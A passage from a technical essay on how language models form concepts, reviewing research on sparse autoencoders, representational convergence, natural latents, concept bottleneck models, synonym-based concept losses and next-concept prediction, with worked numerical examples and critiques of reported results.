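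Larger autoencoders add missing concepts, but they also cause a problem by merging concepts that smaller ones keep separate. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder may have six entries, one per colour and one per shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger one may have nine, one for each combination. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and a blue square is their sum. With separate entries, the sparsity penalty $\|z\|_1$ is $1 + 1 = 2$. With a single "blue square" entry, whose direction also has length 1, it is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Both reconstruct the blue square equally well, so the penalty favours the merged entry whenever the autoencoder has room for it.

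Leask and colleagues looked for such merging by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions that the first had learned. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the original directions, so many entries were not simply sums of parts. The study covers two fairly small language models and one family of tools, and Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist. Still, the user's choice of the number of entries partly determines which concepts the autoencoder learns.

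It is also unclear how finely to divide obligation. It includes promises, debts and the duties of an office, and a promise to a child may deserve its own concept. This hierarchy also makes sparsity awkward. If obligation and promise each have an entry, every promise activates both. As with the blue square, the sparsity penalty falls if the promise entry absorbs the obligation direction. The obligation entry would then represent a strange concept, active for debts and duties but not for promises.

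The same sentence can create an obligation in one context and not in another. "I'll be at your house at eight" is a promise to a friend who has cooked dinner and a threat to a debtor who is hiding. Whether the concept applies therefore depends on both the sentence and the situation, so a loss computed on each sentence in isolation can't train a network to form it.

### Which layer, and which solution?

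Even with perfect labels, someone has to decide where in the network to apply the new term. Early layers may not yet have combined the sentence with its context, and the last layers may mostly encode the next word. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. They compared the models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score between 0 and 1 for how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. It averaged 0.875 for the layers before that point and 0.274 for the layers after. A constraint that suits one model's late layers may therefore not suit another's.

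A network can also satisfy the new term without using the result. It could compute obligation at layer 12, as the loss demands, and ignore it in every later layer. Usama and Chang's probe found information about whether a model's answer was correct, but removing the directions it relied on changed only 1.5–5.5% of the models' answers. (This is weak evidence, since the probe was right 66% of the time when always guessing the more common outcome would have given 63%.)

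Many solutions can also have equal loss, like the two networks that drew the same skull. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that such networks may behave differently on new inputs, so standard tests aren't enough to tell which solution training has found. Adding a term to the loss rules out some of these solutions, but a term that covers only labelled sentences doesn't determine what the network does with unlabelled ones.

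### How little one concept changes the loss

Perhaps a researcher could skip the extra term, try many network designs, and keep the one with the lowest next-token loss, on the theory that better concepts give better predictions. But a single concept barely affects the average. Suppose the concept of obligation saves 0.5 bit on one token in 10,000. That is a large saving where it occurs, enough to raise the probability of the right word from 20% to 28%. Averaged over all tokens, it is

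$$\frac{0.5}{10{,}000} = 0.00005 \text{ bit}$$

An average loss of 3 bits would fall by about 0.002%. If two runs of the same design differed by just 0.001 bit because of their random seeds, that difference would be twenty times as large as the drop. Measuring the loss only on the relevant tokens would make the drop easy to see, but someone would have to know which tokens those are.

This rarity is much more of a problem for the researcher than for the network. The gradient is an average over tokens that gives rare and common ones equal weight. A batch of 4 million tokens contains about 400 where the concept of obligation matters. The network can learn from those 400 if their gradients point in similar directions while the gradients of the other tokens are unrelated and largely cancel. At that rate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains a billion such cases. Each case shows only one of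 the words that could have come next, so averaging over possible continuations would make the signal less noisy, but no more frequent.

There is a rough way to estimate whether a concept is worth its cost. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, about how an ideal Bayesian learner chooses between solutions. After $n$ examples, it favours the one with the lower value of

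$$nL + C\ln n$$

where $L$ is the average loss in nats and $C$ measures the solution's complexity. A simpler but less accurate solution can therefore win while $n$ is small. The saving of 0.00005 bit is about 0.000035 nat. If having the concept raises $C$ by 10, the solution without it wins until about 4.4 million tokens. If it raises $C$ by 1,000, the change comes at about 580 million, which is still a tiny part of a modern corpus. Nobody knows the real cost of a concept in these units, and networks train by gradient descent on tokens that aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative. They do suggest that rarity alone needn't stop a large model from learning obligation.

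However, the model learns whatever lowers the loss on those tokens. That might be one concept of obligation, or separate rules for promises, debts and official duties, much as GPT-2 small seemed to learn one grammatical pattern separately for each class of verbs.

### Would any good model find the right concepts?

A list of concepts may be unnecessary if the world's structure already makes some concepts more useful than others. The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds will come to use similar abstractions, because some summaries of the world help any mind make predictions. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's research, distinguishes this from a second hypothesis, which describes such abstractions mathematically in terms of redundant information.

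Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem along these lines. Two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each observer's variable has to account for everything that connects the two observations. Alice wants a guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be. She has one exactly when her variable $\Lambda$ meets two conditions:

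$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda) = P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The first condition is that the observations are independent once $\Lambda$ is known. The second is that either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. The temperature of a gas meets both, at least approximately, if the observations are the detailed states of two distant parts of it. Either state is enough to work out the temperature, and once the temperature is known, one state gives no further information about the other.

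The proof is short. Alice can compute $\Lambda$ from either observation, so the two observations share it. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it determines $\Lambda$. Conversely, Bob can use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his hidden variable. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases only if she can compute it from either observation alone, which is the second condition. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately.

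Suppose a woman promises to visit in chapter 3 of a novel and apologises for staying at home in chapter 9. If a reader can infer the obligation from either chapter alone, then any model that fully accounts for the connection between the chapters must contain the information that the obligation existed. This is a good reason to expect many models to contain the concepts that can be inferred from many parts of a text. But the ladder sentence may be the only evidence of its obligation, and some data has no natural latent at all. The guarantee also doesn't constrain how a model represents the information, so a model that stores chapter 3 word for word satisfies it, just as Bob does when he uses $X_1$.

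### Do real models converge?

The evidence comes mostly from research on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even when some train on text and others on images. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both kinds of model. The overlap with vision models was larger for better language models.

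*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the similarity scores were misleading. On some measures, wider networks get higher scores by chance. Deeper networks do too, because researchers don't know which layers will be similar and so report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 such pairs. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, recomputed the best match many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffling could produce. With this correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

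Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the agreement on neighbours extends to fine detail. In a set of 1,024 items, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may be the few other vehicles. In a set of millions, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make for the language model. The overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of 0.35–0.62 on the larger sets, so a higher overlap is possible at that scale. Models trained on text and models trained on images therefore seem to form the same broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

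Researchers still dispute whether convergence is only local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the items. Better models agreed more on which items were linked, which suggested that convergence is not only local. They agreed much less on the lengths of the links. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replied that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the local result. It also showed that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend, and concluded that global convergence remains an open question.

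The case for convergence looks stronger for language models alone. Koepke and colleagues found that six models agreed closely on how captions within a category relate to each other, with correlations of 0.94–0.98. But networks can be similar without any training. In Usama and Chang's study, networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics.

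Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that they separate the concepts. CKA, shared neighbours and spanning trees depend only on the items' relative positions, so they give the same results for the code $(s, t)$, which keeps size and brightness separate, as for its rotated version $(a, b)$, which mixes them.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge overwhelming, but sees no consensus on what they converge on. According to *an ontology of representations limits of universality*, current systems converge on the statistics of the world at a human scale, as human instruments and theories present it, rather than on one objective set of concepts. This seems plausible for language models, which are trained on much of the same text. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity scores don't establish what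 a representation is about, and recommends studying how a system uses the representation in a task.

### Pointing at a concept with words

Even if a model already contains the concept of obligation, using the word may not be enough to pick it out. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* explains why, using trees as an example. People decide whether something is a tree by some procedure, and a good enough fake can make that procedure give the wrong answer. A model that predicts what people write needs to predict the procedure's output, mistakes included. It has less use for the concept of what is actually a tree. Asking for "actual" trees doesn't help, because the model then has to interpret "actual", a word it learned from the same people. The post calls this "passing the buck".

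Obligation works the same way. A man who believes in a forged IOU will write as if he owes the money. To predict his letters, a model has to represent what he believes he owes, and the forgery matters only if someone later discovers it. Text contains such discoveries, as well as textbooks on contract law, so representing the difference between owing money and believing one owes it can help a model predict some text. The post allows that the real concept may be useful to the model, or easy to derive from concepts that are, but predicts that this will become less likely as models move further from human ways of thinking. A botanist can settle the question about the tree, but it is unclear to what extent there is a fact about obligation beyond what people would accept after reflection.

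### What an assumption of sparse changes can buy

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for finding the concepts that affect a particular behaviour of a language model, without concept labels or hand-made pairs. In the main example, a model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers "yes" for high-income occupations and "no" for low-income ones. For those in between, it answers "yes" more often for men than for women. This gives four classes of behaviour, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender. The user supplies only the classes, which can come from grouping the model's output probabilities.

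The method trains an encoder that turns the model's activations into a short code $\hat z$, here with two entries. The loss has two parts. One rewards the code for predicting the class $c$, on the assumption that the probability of a class is proportional to $\exp(w_c \cdot z)$, where $z$ holds the true concepts. Goyal and colleagues prove that this recovers the concepts up to a linear transformation, so they may still be mixed. The other part compares examples $i$ from class $k$ with examples $j$ from class $l$:

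$$\min_{i,j}\,\|\hat z_j - \hat z_i - \delta_{kl}\|^2$$

The vector $\delta_{kl}$ is learned, but only one of its entries may be nonzero, and together these vectors must cover every entry of the code. This expresses the key assumption that, for any two classes, changing a single concept can move some examples from one class to the other, and that each concept does this for at least one pair of classes. Under both assumptions, the code matches the true concepts except for their order and scale.

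The most important pair of classes in the example is men and women with medium incomes, who differ only in gender. As with two pictures that differ only in size, a mixed code has to change both entries, so the loss can't reach zero. Other pairs can be less informative. If one step in occupation counts as much as the difference in gender, a woman with a high income and a man with a medium one differ along a diagonal, and a code rotated by 45 degrees has to change only one entry.

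Goyal and colleagues tested the method on real biographies with simulated answers, so that the correct concepts were known. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.86 out of 1 for disentanglement. An encoder trained to reconstruct the activations and predict the class, without the sparse comparison, scored 0.05. The two most predictive features of a sparse autoencoder scored 0.49 at the best layer, and 0.76 when the researchers used the true gender and occupation to choose the features. However, the simulation was designed to satisfy the sparsity assumption. In a test on real refusals by Llama, the two entries seemed to correspond to how harmful a request was and to its topic, but there were no known correct concepts to compare them with.

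The same idea could separate obligation from the hearer's wishes. Suppose a model reads a short story and predicts how a man reacts when a woman doesn't come to see him. If he was looking forward to her visit, he is resentful if she had promised to come and disappointed if she had only said she might. If he didn't want her to come, he is relieved, whether she had threatened to visit or was an inspector with a duty to visit. The first two cases differ only in obligation, so the loss can separate obligation from the wish without anyone labelling either. Promises and threats can stay in the data, because the method needs only some pairs of stories that differ in one relevant concept, and it finds these pairs automatically.

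This approach requires someone to choose a behaviour that each concept affects independently, and to decide how many concepts to look for. Real reactions also depend on affection, money and many other things, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsity assumption is hard to verify. Their encoder extracts concepts from an already trained model. They did not test whether the same loss could make a model form a concept it lacks.

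## Can people or other models supply the concepts to be learned?

A more direct way to teach a network a concept is to label it in the training data and train the network to predict the labels. This used to be impractical for general text, because there is no agreed list of concepts and hiring people to label a trillion words would cost too much. Language models can now write such a list and do the labelling. Researchers have used them to tag passages with named topics and to group words that can replace each other in a sentence.

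### Named concepts in the middle of a network

In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model, a network in two stages. The first stage, $\phi$, turns an input $x$ into a score for each concept on a fixed list. The second, $\psi$, receives only these scores and predicts the answer $y$. For example, a network that prices fruit from photographs could first score each fruit for "ripe" and "bruised" and then compute the price from the two scores. Each training example needs a price and the correct concept labels $c$. Joint training of the two stages lowers

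$$L = L_{\text{task}}(\psi(\phi(x)), y) + \lambda\,L_{\text{concept}}(\phi(x), c)$$

If $\psi$ is linear, the price is a weighted sum of the scores, so anyone can see how much "bruised" took off it.

The scores can carry more information than the concepts they are named after, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the price also depends on the variety of fruit, which isn't on the list. The first stage could give ripe fruit a score of 0.99 for "ripe" if the variety is expensive and 0.97 if it is cheap. This raises the concept loss for the cheap variety only from 0.010 to 0.030, but a nonlinear second stage can then treat any score above 0.98 as a sign of an expensive variety. A linear second stage can also use leaked information if concepts overlap. For example, if the list contains both "ripe" and "unripe", their scores should add up to 1, and equal large weights on both will amplify small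 deviations from that sum.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. One can still correctly calculate how much the concept's score affects the output, but the name "sports" no longer fully explains that effect.

Koh and colleagues dealt with leakage by training the second stage on the true labels instead of the predicted scores. The second stage then doesn't learn to infer the variety from the "ripe" score, but it also can't take the variety into account, so its price estimates become less accurate. For fruit, one could fix this by adding the variety to the list of concepts, but a list for general text will always leave something out.

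### Where 33,732 labels come from

Guide Labs, a company that sells this approach, applied the idea to language models and added some capacity for whatever the list omits. The results below are the company's own.

To make the list, Guide Labs had the language model Mistral Small write 10 to 15 tags for each of 44 million short passages from web pages, papers, mathematics and code. A program grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters. The language model then rated how coherent each cluster was. About 17,000 were dropped for low ratings, and the model named the rest. Guide Labs merged near-duplicates and added a few short lists, such as one of about 80 tones, which left 33,732 labels. Nearly all are topics, such as "Blockchain-based digital assets". A much smaller model then learned to assign the labels and applied them to 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

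People took part only in the checking. In one study, they saw the words that were unusually common in a concept's passages, and in 55% of their answers they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. They then rated possible names for 34 concepts from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The language model's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72. The names are good, but the assignment of labels to passages is less impressive. A language model rated the relevance of the assigned labels at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means that the concept is at least minimally present.

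The labels apply to whole passages, while the network scores every token. The concept loss therefore combines the scores $k_t$ of all tokens in the passage into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

$$k_{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

A passage gets a score of 0.95 if a single token scores 0.95 or if 150 tokens score 0.02 each, so this loss doesn't distinguish a concept that the network has located from a faint signal spread over the whole passage. The loss also treats every unlabelled concept as absent, although the labelling model may have missed it.

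### What is left for unnamed concepts

The largest model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights and learns by filling in masked tokens. (Guide Labs also tried the method on smaller models that predict the next token.) A concept layer sits between the network's last layer and its output, and splits the representation $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Each named concept has a learned direction, and $\hat{k}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the concept's score. The second part, $\hat{u}$, is the same kind of sum for a set of unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, the score of each possible output word is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions, and one can break down the first part's contribution by concept. To steer the model towards a concept, one adds more of its direction.

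Because $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left over, the three parts always add up to $h$, so in normal use the "bottleneck" layer doesn't restrict what reaches the output. Training randomly drops $\varepsilon$ so that the model can't depend on it. Another loss term trains the unnamed part to reproduce what the correct named concepts leave out, and a further one penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts.

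To limit leakage, the program at first passes on the correct labels instead of the model's own scores, as Koh and colleagues did. It does so less often as training goes on, because the finished model will have to rely on its own scores. But the loss for predicting words can then again lead the model to encode extra information in its scores.

Guide Labs reports that the concept layer accounts for about 88% of Steerling-8B's predictions. This figure is the layer's share of the total absolute contributions from its named part, its unnamed part and the remainder outside it. Because it combines the named and unnamed parts, it doesn't show how much the named concepts explain. It can also be high when the remainder has a large effect on the result. If the named part adds 10 to a word's score, the unnamed part subtracts 9 and the remainder adds 1, the figure is 95%, although the remainder supplies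 half of the final score of 2.

The claim about disentanglement is also narrow. Guide Labs found that the models' representations became "more disentangled" with more training compute, and Steerling-8B scored better than expected from the smaller models (1.55 against 2.19, where lower is better). But the score is the same correlation penalty that training lowers, and it compares only the named part as a whole with the unnamed part as a whole. A model could mix sports with gender inside the named part without affecting the score. The score also falls to a quarter if the unnamed part merely shrinks to half its size. In image research, "disentangled" meant that each factor was separate from every other, which is a far stronger property.

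Better evidence is that the concepts' directions favour suitable output words. For a sample of concepts, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matched the output words that its direction favours most. The average rose with compute and reached 3.77 for Steerling-8B. No loss term directly rewards this match. The test could also reveal some leakage, for example if words about gender ranked at the top for "sports".

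### The cost in capability

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is respectable, but we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap is due to the concept layer and how much to less training.

Guide Labs tested this more directly by training smaller models of many sizes on the same data, with and without the concept layer. For models that predict the next token, doubling the compute lowered the best achievable loss by about 4.1% without the layer and 4.7% with it, so the layer did not hurt performance more at larger scales. The faster improvement with the layer is probably an artefact, because in the smallest models the concept layer had more weights than the rest of the network, which made them start out worse. All of these runs used less than 1% of the compute of Steerling-8B,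 so any estimate of the layer's effect on performance at that size is an extrapolation.

The evidence suggests that a language model can learn thousands of labelled concepts without losing much capability, and that the labels make those concepts convenient for users to work with. This does not establish that the model reasons with the concepts. The concept layer comes after all the others, so the rest of the network can compute its answer in some other way, as long as the result can be expressed in terms of named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder.

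### Fixing only a few concepts

Someone who cares about three concepts doesn't need 33,732. One can choose a direction $e$ for each important concept before training, label a few examples of it, and pull their representations towards that direction with a term such as

$$L_{\text{fix}} = 1 - \frac{h \cdot e}{\|h\|\,\|e\|}$$

If the chosen direction is (1,0) and a labelled example has the representation (3,4), the cosine is 0.6 and the loss term, one minus the cosine, is 0.4. The advantage of choosing the direction in advance is that nobody has to search for the concept after training. Reducing the first coordinate weakens the concept. Concepts without a fixed direction can arrange themselves however the main task requires.

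A network could lower this term by moving every input towards (1,0), whether or not the concept is present, so another term has to keep unrelated inputs away. The original term also shouldn't reach zero, because the labelled examples would then all point in exactly the same direction, and the representation could hardly distinguish a promise to a friend from a mortgage. A milder version fixes only some coordinates and leaves the others free.

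However, the free coordinates may still contain a second copy of the concept. If so, reducing the first coordinate doesn't remove the concept from the model. To check, one would have to train a new probe on the remaining coordinates.

### Concepts as interchangeable words

A passage can be about a broad topic such as safety without any particular word depending on that topic. Three 2026 papers co-written by Chen Shani work at the level of single words and reward a language model for predicting any word from a set of synonyms.

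Iyer and colleagues did this for nouns. They took the replacements from WordNet, a database of word meanings, or asked a language model for words that fit the sentence. They also tried broader terms, such as "dessert" for "cake". Their loss averages over the $N$ words in the set:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(t_n)$$

*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* instead adds up the probabilities before taking the loss. In the sun example, with 32% each for "safety" and "protection", the pooled loss is 0.45 and the averaged loss is 1.14. If the split changes to 60% and 4%, the pooled loss stays the same because the total is still 64%, but the averaged loss rises to 1.86. The averaged loss therefore pushes the model towards using all the words equally often, which is wrong for most synonyms.

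Iyer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 8,000 sentences at a time and then fine-tuned it on seven benchmarks. They report that the concept models were consistently better than ordinary ones, but I find this hard to see in the scores. On detecting fake news, the best of 32 concept models reached 71.8% and the best of eight ordinary ones 71.3%. With four times as many attempts, a lead this small could easily be luck. On hate speech the two best scores were equal. Scores also varied widely between similar runs. One kind of concept model scored 84% on a set of language tasks after training on YouTube comments, but 34% after training on a mixture of sources. The most successful variant used WordNet's broader terms and ignored the sentence, so its success did not come from a precise grasp of meaning in context.

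*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* used more models and better controls. It took the replacements from the trained model's 100 most likely next words and kept those that had similar representations or that a chat version of the same model accepted. The concept loss was switched off once the set's total probability exceeded 60%.

### Conceptizer's vocabulary and losses

Zheng and Shani built one fixed vocabulary of concepts for all models to share. They collected up to 25 sentences for each of about 173,000 nouns, verbs and adjectives. They used two language models and WordNet to generate replacements for the word in each sentence, and a larger language model, gpt-oss-120B, to judge which replacements preserved the meaning. For "safety" in a sentence about sun safety tips, the larger model kept three of 43 candidates: "protection", "prevention" and "care". It rejected "security", which it accepted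 in most other sentences containing "safety".

A program then grouped the accepted words for each of nearly 6,000 common words into senses. It merged senses of different words if they shared at least a third of their combined vocabulary. One sense of "bulwark" has 44 words and one sense of "defence" has 53. They share 25 of their 72 distinct words, or 35%, so they became a single concept, number 1450, which also contains "safety", "shield" and "moat". The final vocabulary has 9,061 concepts, typically with about 20 words each.

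The training loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{concept}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{retention}}$$

The first loss applies at every position. The concept loss applies only where the text contains a word with a suitable concept and replacements, which is at most 0.24% of positions. At all other positions, the retention loss penalises the model for departing from its original predictions.

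At each of these positions, the concept loss compares two distributions over concepts, a target $q$ and the model's own $p$:

$$L_{\text{concept}} = -\sum_c q(c) \log p(c)$$

In the sun example, "safety" gets 37% of the target because it is the word in the text. The replacements "protection" (36%), "prevention" (23%) and "care" (4%) get shares based on how often the judge accepted them across the 25 sentences. Concept 1450 gets all of the share for "safety" and slightly more than half of the shares for "protection" and "prevention", a total of 68.7%. The rest goes to other concepts that contain the replacements.

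The model's own figure for concept 1450 is only 5.23%, but this doesn't show that it missed the meaning, since it gives "safety" and "protection" 32% each. The figure is low because each word's probability is divided evenly among all its concepts. "Safety" belongs to nine concepts, so it contributes 3.6 percentage points, and "protection" belongs to 22, so it contributes 1.5. Even a model that was certain of "safety" would give the concept only 11%.

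No prediction could give the concept more than 50%, and a model would reach 50% only by predicting "safeg", a fragment that entered the concept through the misspelling "safeguat". For 58% of the training examples for Llama models, the target for the main concept is higher than any prediction can achieve.

A loss with an unreachable target can still move the model's predictions in a useful direction. On the first training step, the concept loss slightly raises the score of "protection", whereas next-token prediction would lower it. It raises "safety" about ten times as much, because that word's probability is split among fewer concepts. It also raises "fortress" and "bunker", which make no sense in the sentence, but by negligible amounts because the model assigns them such low probabilities.

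After 50,000 steps, the smallest Llama model gave "protection" a probability of 42%, compared with 39% after ordinary training on the same text. But the total for "safety" and its three replacements was 71%, compared with 76% after ordinary training. The total was also lower for the smallest Falcon model (47% against 77%), and higher only for the smallest Qwen model (76% against 67%). These results are weak evidence because they come from a single sentence in the training data, but they count against a method that is supposed to move probability towards a shared meaning.

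Zheng and Shani trained nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 1 to 8 billion weights. On new text, all nine gave both the original word and its accepted replacements a higher probability than after ordinary training. For the smallest Llama model, the typical probability of the original word rose from 0.10% to 0.27%, and the combined probability of its replacements rose from 0.22% to 0.46%. Predictions over all tokens got somewhat worse.

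### Do the gains come from meaning?

To test whether real synonyms matter, Zheng and Shani also trained models with randomised ones. They gave each word the replacements of an unrelated word and chose its main concept at random from its own concepts. They compared Conceptizer with these models, with ordinary next-token training and with the original models. On science questions, Conceptizer scored higher in 26 of the 27 comparisons (nine models against three alternatives). It also scored higher in 26 of 27 on recognising sentiment, emotion and toxicity, where a simple classifier predicted the answer from the model's representations. It beat ordinary training by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points on the science questions and by 0.5 to 1.0 on sentiment. It was no better on commonsense tasks, where Conceptizer, ordinary training and the original model each came first for three of the nine models.

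The random synonyms make a good control for the extra variety of words, but not for the extra attention that certain words receive. The program averages the concept loss over very few positions, so at those positions it has roughly 400 times the weight of the next-token loss. Zheng and Shani therefore tried another version for the smallest model of each family. It gave the same extra weight to the correct word alone, without any synonyms. The accuracy on science questions, in percent, was:

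| Training | Llama 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Falcon3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 58.0 | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| Random synonyms | 58.6 | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Real synonyms (Conceptizer) | 59.2 | 65.4 | 64.0 |
| Extra weight on the correct word | 59.5 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

The version without synonyms did slightly better than Conceptizer for two of the three models. The scores for sentiment were nearly identical. So the 26 wins don't show that training on shared meanings caused the gains. Paying more attention to a few informative words may be enough to produce them. On a broader set of 40 tasks that use the models' representations, ordinary training gave the best average for five of the nine models and Conceptizer for three.

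Single-word replacements also can't capture a meaning that no word in the sentence expresses, such as the obligation in the sentence about the borrowed ladder. Words without a substitute get no concept target either. Zheng and Shani name "insulin" as a typical case, and they tell the judge that a real concept like radium may have no synonyms. Targets can also be wrong for the context. In "light water reactor", "light" means ordinary rather than heavy water, but the Falcon models get a target for a concept about illumination.

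Most importantly, the judge could already identify which words mean the same in a given sentence. It has 120 billion weights, many times more than the models it helps to train, so Conceptizer partly passes a large model's distinctions on to smaller ones. That may well be worth doing, but it can't explain how the large model learned those distinctions, presumably without synonym sets.

The researchers' best answer comes from *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, which also included models that gave extra weight to nouns, verbs and adjectives without using synonyms. The researchers compared each concept model with the weighted model closest to it at predicting ordinary text. The weighted models predicted the nouns, verbs and adjectives better, but the concept models' measures of sentence similarity matched people's ratings more closely, on average across nine collections of sentence pairs. Models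 trained with random synonyms also matched the ratings less well than the concept models, and they did worse as the random synonyms received more weight. Since the ratings came from people and not from the model that chose the synonyms, this is good evidence that the synonyms changed the representations in a meaningful way. Conceptizer's results support this too, because it gave the accepted replacements more probability than extra weight on the correct word did.

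However, the model seems to learn little from the concept loss. Its agreement with people hardly changed when the researchers applied the loss to only one word per text, or when they cut the training data to a quarter, about half a million tokens. Because the model needed so little training, and the synonyms came from its own list of likely next words, it had probably learned most of these similarities already.

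## Can a language model learn its own units above the word?

Synonym sets and topic labels come from a model that has already learned the concepts. A language model could instead build its own units during training, each covering several words, and learn to predict the next unit as well as the next word. This is a kind of latent prediction, in which the training target is a representation of missing or future text instead of the text itself. A representation can leave out details that are hard to predict and rarely matter, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose.

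The designer of such a system has to decide how much text a unit covers (one token, a few tokens or a whole sentence) and where the target representations come from. If another network supplies them, the new model learns that network's units. If the model supplies its own, it can reach zero loss without learning anything, by giving every input the same representation, such as (0,0). This is the extreme form of collapse, and any system that learns its own units needs some protection against it. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens at once, avoids collapse because its targets come from fixed text, but those targets are still tokens.

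### Targets from another network

Meta's Large Concept Model of 2024 predicts whole sentences. Ahmad and Goel (2025) describe its three parts in *The Future of AI Exploring the Potential of Large Concept Models*. An encoder called SONAR, which handles more than 200 languages, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The core of the model receives the lists for the sentences so far and predicts the next list, which a decoder turns back into text. In one example story, Tim, who isn't very athletic, has tried out for several teams, and the core predicts a sentence in which he decides to train on his own.

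Collapse isn't a danger here, because the core can't change the targets that SONAR provides. But many sentences could come next, and the core has to produce one of them. It does this by diffusion, starting from a noisy list and removing the noise in steps until it reaches a plausible sentence. Different starting points can therefore lead to different sentences.

A sentence is a poor candidate for a concept, though. Most sentences in a long text are new, so the units rarely recur. The unit for "She promised to come" also combines a promise, a woman and a future visit, and the training does not require the core to separate them. Ahmad and Goel expect the method to make long texts more coherent, but this is weak evidence because they rely partly on blog posts, videos and social media.

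CoCoMix, the method in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025), uses smaller units. A trained language model reads the text, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites its activations as features. The new model learns to predict these features and mixes its prediction into its own activations, so that the probability of each token depends on earlier concepts $c$ as well as earlier tokens $x$:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c_{<t})$$

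These features often have a recognisable meaning, but Leask and colleagues found that they depend partly on the size of the autoencoder. The method also requires another network that has already formed the concepts.

### Next-concept prediction, step by step

Liu, Song and colleagues trained a model, ConceptLM, to build the targets from its own representations, and published it in February 2026 in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*. In September, a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a much larger version in the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*. The two models work in nearly the same way, and the settings below are from the larger one.

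The first 16 layers process tokens as in any language model. The model then averages the representations of every four consecutive tokens, and each average is the "concept" for those four tokens. If each representation had only two numbers, for example, four tokens with (1,0), (3,2), (2,2) and (2,0) would have the concept (2,1).

Next, the program rounds the average using codebooks, which are sets of learned vectors. To keep the codebooks small, it cuts the list of 4,096 numbers into 32 pieces and gives each piece its own codebook with 128 entries. It then replaces each piece with the nearest entry. In the small example, each piece is a single number. If the first codebook contains 0 and 1.8, and the second contains −1 and 1.2, then (2,1) becomes (1.8, 1.2). A loss term moves the chosen entries towards the values they replaced, here 2 and 1. The real model has only 4,096 entries in total,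 but they allow $128^{32}$ combinations, or about $3 \times 10^{67}$.

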